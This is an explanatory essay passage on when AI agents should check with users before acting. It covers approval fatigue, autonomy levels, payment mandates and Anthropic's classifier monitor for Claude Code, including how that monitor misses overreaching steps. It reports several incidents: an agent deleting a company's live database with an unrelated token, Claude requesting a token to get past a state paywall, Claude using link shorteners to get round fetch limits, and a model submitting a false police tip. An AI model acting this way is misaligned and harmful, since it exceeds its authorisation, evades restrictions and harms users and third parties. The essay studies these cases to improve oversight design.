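The harm done by interrupting also varies. If a cheap fare expires at midnight, waiting for an answer might cost the user $80 and annoy her. Sometimes the agent can make a question less disruptive by delaying it. In the example of the three alerts, Ferreira would have the agent raise the warning from work at once, hold the health alert until a pause and summarise the school messages later. If the school messages were about a child on the way to hospital, the agent would raise them first and might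 pass the work warning to a colleague.

The main weakness of the calculation is that the agent usually has to estimate *p* itself. If it puts the chance of an objection to the $31,000 commitment at one in 10,000, asking appears to save only $2.79, so the agent goes ahead without asking. An agent that overestimates how well it can predict its user will therefore ask too rarely, and language models have so far been poor at predicting what particular people would say.

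### Why frequent questions protect less

The value of *q* depends on how often the agent asks. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that over time approval fatigue develops, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

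Perhaps 93% of the requests were fine, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Estimating *q* requires knowing how many of the bad requests people caught. But someone who has clicked "approve" forty times may well read the next request less carefully than the first.

Suppose the agent asks the user about forty $12 substitutions. The questions save her about $24 in unwanted groceries but cost her $200 in interruptions. They also lower *q* from 0.9 to 0.5, making her less likely to notice a problem with the $31,000 commitment. Asking about that commitment now saves $310 on average instead of $558, and a fixed price of $5 per interruption doesn't include this $248 loss.

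Following the formula mechanically can make matters worse. For a $300 purchase with a 10% chance of an objection, asking saves $27 if the user is attentive (*q* = 0.9), but only $3 if *q* has fallen to 0.1. An agent following the formula would then buy without asking, although the purchase is as risky as before. It would be better to drop the trivial questions, or to give the agent a spending limit that doesn't depend on the user's attention.

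Many programmers deal with the problem by approving less and watching more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code and of Anthropic's models in other companies' products, mostly between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, up from 5% among people who had used it around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the software finishes, asks something or is stopped.

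Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's models sorted the reasons for its stops into groups, the most common of which were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
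| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops were requests for help with the task, and only about one in nine was for permission. The researchers caution that the software may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that requiring human approval for every action would be a mistake, and that what matters is whether people can step in when they need to. Anthropic makes such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures on experienced users do support it for programming, where people can test code and usually restore an earlier version. This approach works less well for a personal AI agent that writes to strangers at night. Its user isn't watching, and by the time she steps in, the recipient may already have read a promise the agent made.

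The data also suggest an agent could ask about irreversible steps without asking constantly. Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions in other companies' products appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would ask eight times a day. The share would probably be higher for an agent that mainly handles correspondence, since almost half the sampled actions were in software engineering.

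### Decisions that are the user's to make

Suppose an AI agent finds an online petition to save a local library. The user goes there every week, has complained to friends about the closure, and would almost certainly sign. Signing is free. The agent should still check with her first, even though by the calculation above it should sign for her, because a signature on a petition is supposed to show that a person has decided to support it, and she hasn't decided anything. Consent also requires the person to decide, however well the software can predict the decision.

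An AI agent may also need the user's authority to make a decision that she could properly leave to someone else. A user might let her agent choose a restaurant, or even a school for her daughter, though few parents would. But if she has only asked it to collect school brochures, it shouldn't accept a place, even if she would love the school and could get the deposit back.

Under the Restatement of Agency, a human agent must interpret the principal's instructions as a reasonable person in his position would, given what he knows about her aims and circumstances. If he realises that an instruction could mean two things, and he can easily reach her, he should normally ask her to clarify. He should also hesitate to read a general instruction as permission for an act she didn't mention if that act would have serious legal consequences.

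Suppose Nora asks Felix to clear out a cupboard before a tenant arrives, and he finds a box of old letters inside. If the tenant is coming next month, he should ring Nora before throwing the letters away. If the tenant is at the door and Nora is on a plane, he can take the box home. Her instruction allows that whether or not she meant him to throw the letters away, and she can still decide about them later. Software has no such legal duty, but its designers can make it follow the same rule.

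The reason for asking also depends on how one sees the AI agent. On the extension view, the agent is not a second party that needs the user's permission. When a person hesitates before signing a lease, she is thinking it over, and a prompt from her AI agent would be part of that thinking. This explains why the agent should ask when a lot is at stake, but it is harder to explain why it must ask about the petition if the stored preference to sign is already hers.

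On the tool view, a prompt is a safety feature, like the switch that stops a food processor when someone lifts the lid. The user has good reason to want one, especially if the law treats whatever the software sends as her own message. The tool view also gives a simple reason to ask her about the petition, since a tool can't decide to sign it.

The proxy view is the best fit for questions of authority, because a proxy that reaches the limits of its authorisation has to ask for more. It should ask even if it is sure the user would be pleased. A provider can adopt this rule without settling whether software can really be a proxy, since the rule only requires comparing the next step with what the user has permitted.

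### Levels of autonomy, signed mandates and permission rules

One way to put these ideas into practice is to decide in advance how much the user takes part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to planning a weekend away.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the trip, and the agent helps when she wants it to |
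| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can edit the plan or take over a step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, asking for her preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent arranges everything, and she can only watch or switch it off |

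Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the software's capability. Even a very capable agent can work at level 1, so better software need not ask less. A single user may want level 5 for deleting spam and level 2 for applying for a job, so it seems better to set a level for each kind of task than for the whole product.

Level 4 is the most natural setting for an integrated AI agent, and it depends on the agent recognising which acts are consequential. Feng and colleagues leave open how to ensure this, how to prevent meaningless approvals, and how to stop a badly behaved agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier steps.

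They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may work. A change to the agent's model or tools could invalidate the certificate, which would offer some protection if the agent were updated overnight. To find an agent's level, testers would let it attempt tasks alone and then add human help until it succeeded. This would measure how much help the agent needs, but testers would need a different test to check whether it stops for permission. An agent that finished every task by exceeding its instructions would look highly autonomous, but that would not justify letting it work alone.

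Payment systems can record permission more precisely. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, she signs an intent mandate with conditions like a maximum price. The agent can complete the purchase once those conditions are met.

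A signed mandate would help a bank that can see what an agent spent but not what the user allowed. It would also give the agent a clear reason to check back when no purchase fits the conditions. But a signature doesn't show that the user read what she signed, and the conditions may leave out something she thought was obvious. If she signs for two concert tickets under $100 each, two seats at opposite ends of the hall would satisfy the mandate. A mandate for purchases also wouldn't cover a promise the agent makes by email.

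Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a second AI model to decide whether to block a step. The agent can read files and make ordinary changes within a project without this check. For riskier steps, the second model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given the agent permission to start fixing it.

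This is stricter than the law for human helpers, which lets Felix advertise Nora's piano without asking her. The stricter rule is reasonable for deleting files, but an assistant booking a holiday would be tiresome if it asked about every step the user hadn't mentioned.

In tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, though the sample is small and the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't cover overwriting the project's history. These mistakes suggest that working out what someone has agreed to can be harder than seeing that a step is dangerous.

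If the second model blocks three steps in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a human has to decide. If Claude Code is running with nobody available to ask, it exits instead.

### A deleted database and a way round a fee

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived to collect cars on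 Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it "should have asked you first". This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model will write a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one. More significantly, Crane says the project's rules already prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps that nobody had requested.

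If the reply is accurate, calculating the expected loss wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have used the value of some test files instead of the value of the whole business. Asking whether the agent had authority to delete the data gives the right answer without an estimate. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, not knowing that it could also delete data.

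Crane argues that written rules can't be the only protection, and that services should require a confirmation the agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to the owner's phone. This seems right for deleting a database, which is rare and easy for a hosting company to recognise. Railway's system had accepted the command without confirmation. Crane wrote while he was still trying to recover the data and was angry with both companies. The AI Incident Database records that Railway later helped restore the data and improve its safeguards.

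The losses were much smaller in the cases of unintended actions by Claude that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including reaching data that was behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on which pages the model could fetch. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

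In one case, Claude retrieved Georgia vote totals that the state normally charges for while an employee was using it for a statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), an old version of the state's website issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being asked to. Claude did not access any individual voter's records.

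The expected loss from this was probably small, so the calculation gives little reason to ask. But the state had the right to charge the fee. If Claude had checked back, the employee could have paid the fee or done without the data, but couldn't have given Claude permission to avoid paying. One of Feng and colleagues' imaginary agents handles a similar obstacle better. When it can't read an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article.

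In another case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of a test. On a police form for information about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam.

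A longer list of prohibitions would have covered this form but probably missed something else. *L* also has to include losses to other people, because a false tip does no harm to the person running the test but could waste a detective's week or send the police to an innocent person's door.

### When to ask

These cases and the two reasons for asking suggest that an AI agent should check back in the following situations:

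1. **It is about to do something that nobody can easily undo, and the user hasn't specifically asked for it.** She can't correct the mistake by interrupting afterwards.
2. **The expected loss is greater than the cost of asking.** The estimate should include harm to other people, and a fixed spending limit should apply as well in case the software is overconfident.
3. **It would have to use a password, card or token for a purpose the user didn't give it for.** Having access to something isn't the same as having permission to use it, as the PocketOS case shows.
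4. **A fee, a refusal or a technical limit is in the way.** Somebody may have put it there on purpose, and the user may have no right to remove it.
5. **The instruction has two reasonable meanings that lead to importantly different results.** A short question is cheaper than doing the wrong thing well.
6. **The act is supposed to express the user's own decision or knowledge.** This covers signing a petition, giving consent and making a witness statement.
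7. **Something has changed that the user probably didn't have in mind when she gave a standing instruction.** A rule about declining dinners wasn't made for a brother's wedding.

When an agent asks for approval, it should state what it is about to do and what the user could lose, because she can't judge a request like "Approve next step?" She also needs to see the question in time to answer it. LookOut withdrew its offer if the user didn't respond, and most AI agents should do the same, since they can't infer what a sleeping user wants from her silence. But waiting is sometimes riskier than acting. If a sensor detects a burst pipe at three in the morning and the user doesn't answer, the agent should shut off the water, which she can turn back on when she wakes up, and let her choose the plumber.
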